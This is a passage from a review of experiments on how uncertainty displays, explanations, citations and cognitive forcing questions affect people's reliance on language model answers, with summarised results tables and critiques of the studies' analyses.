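None of the displays reliably improved sensitivity or final accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Percentages for the whole response or for each argument made people less sure of their own answers but did not make them agree with the model less. The displays did not significantly affect how long people took.

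People who saw a percentage for each argument also opened fewer links and did fewer web searches than people who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let them assess reliability without looking elsewhere. But their assessments were no more accurate than other participants', so they may have relied on the model's confidence scores instead of checking outside evidence. The researchers deliberately kept overconfident scores because current models often produce them, and better-calibrated scores might work better.

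A model can also explain why it is uncertain. Sun (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that highlighted words, prose explanations and chains of thought have different strengths, so no single form suits every task. The thesis includes a method for describing which pieces of evidence conflict or agree, and an experiment that tested the method with 208 online participants. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Show me the evidence*.

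Participants saw eight factual claims, each with a model's verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. They chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same page.

| | No explanation | Explained verdict | Explained uncertainty |
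|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Explaining the uncertainty did not reliably change how often people used the model's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Some participants described explanations that treated the same sentence as evidence both for and against a claim as contradictory and confusing. For example, the model classified one sentence as contradicting the claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, but counted part of that sentence as support because it quoted the claim's wording in order to deny it.

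### Citations and evidence

In the trivia experiment, source links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the researchers had checked that the sources were relevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. They had 303 online participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, and others got citations to pages the system had found for somebody else's question.

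Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust slightly, and adding four more made no clear difference.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence for this is weak. By their estimates, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, but they did not test whether the effect of random citations differs from zero. Their only direct comparison was between answers with random citations that people had checked, which had an average trust rating of 7.55, and answers without citations, which averaged 7.73. The difference was not significant.

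The conclusion is still plausible for readers who don't check citations. Participants had to hover over a citation's number to see where it led, and they did so for only 10% of the answers with citations. The rest of the time, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one and should have had the same effect. Much of the estimated difference between the effects of random and relevant citations probably comes from chance differences between participants.

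People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, perhaps because they already had doubts that led them to check. Those who checked a random citation did not become less trusting of later answers. The experiment measured trust in answers to people's own questions, so it can't show whether citations or checking helped anyone recognise a wrong answer.

People can be much more diligent about checking documents. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The documents were part of the page, and participants had to decide whether the model's verdict was good enough to use. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, so participants couldn't judge a document by its publisher. Some treated statistics as a sign of credibility instead, although a poor source can also include statistics.

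Participants spent an average of 30 minutes on eight claims and a questionnaire, and few people would spend that long checking a chatbot's answers. Written explanations reduced the number of people who opened everything, perhaps because the explanation seemed sufficient. Because every group had the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved people's decisions.

### Asking people to think first

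All these displays let readers accept an answer without thinking about it. *Cognitive forcing* makes this harder, for example by requiring people to commit to their own answer before they see the model's. The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which predates today's chatbots. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

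Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce how much biased AI recommendations influenced decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may also be the most likely to accept a chatbot's answer unread.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing with a language model, though they asked people for reasons rather than for their own answers. Their 214 online participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One group had to say what the model had assumed when it chose a particular step. Another had to pick the most important step and predict what would happen if it failed.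 A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft.

People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors and raised the fewest false alarms, as we would expect if they were better at telling errors from correct reasoning rather than just more suspicious. But they did not differ reliably from people who answered no question. The only group that missed significantly more errors than they did was the one that answered the what-if question.

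In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the question about assumptions instead appeared to roughly halve the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. But this analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and, contrary to the unadjusted results, makes the faulty drafts appear easier to judge than the sound ones. The most likely explanation is that the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback were swapped. If so, the question did help, but the researchers would need to confirm this.

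People did not find the tasks significantly more demanding with the extra questions. They found the what-if question more helpful, but those who answered it missed the most errors. As with Schröppel's self-contained steps, a company that asked users to choose between these designs would probably pick the wrong one.

Participants in the hiring and dermatology experiments also gave their own answers first, and the model's wrong advice still swayed some of them. Neither experiment had a group that saw the model's answer first, so answering first may still have reduced the effect of wrong advice. In the 2026 trial that compared the two orders, physicians benefited from the AI in both.

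The most similar design tested beyond short studies is a tutor that asks questions and withholds the solution, which researchers have tried in schools for weeks or months. Learners in the fence experiment found such a tutor less frustrating than written explanations, even though they practised for longer. In decision tasks, people reported frustration with forcing, perhaps because they wanted an answer and had to wait for it, whereas learners expect to do some of the work. The school trials measured learning but did not test whether students became better at recognising a model's mistakes.
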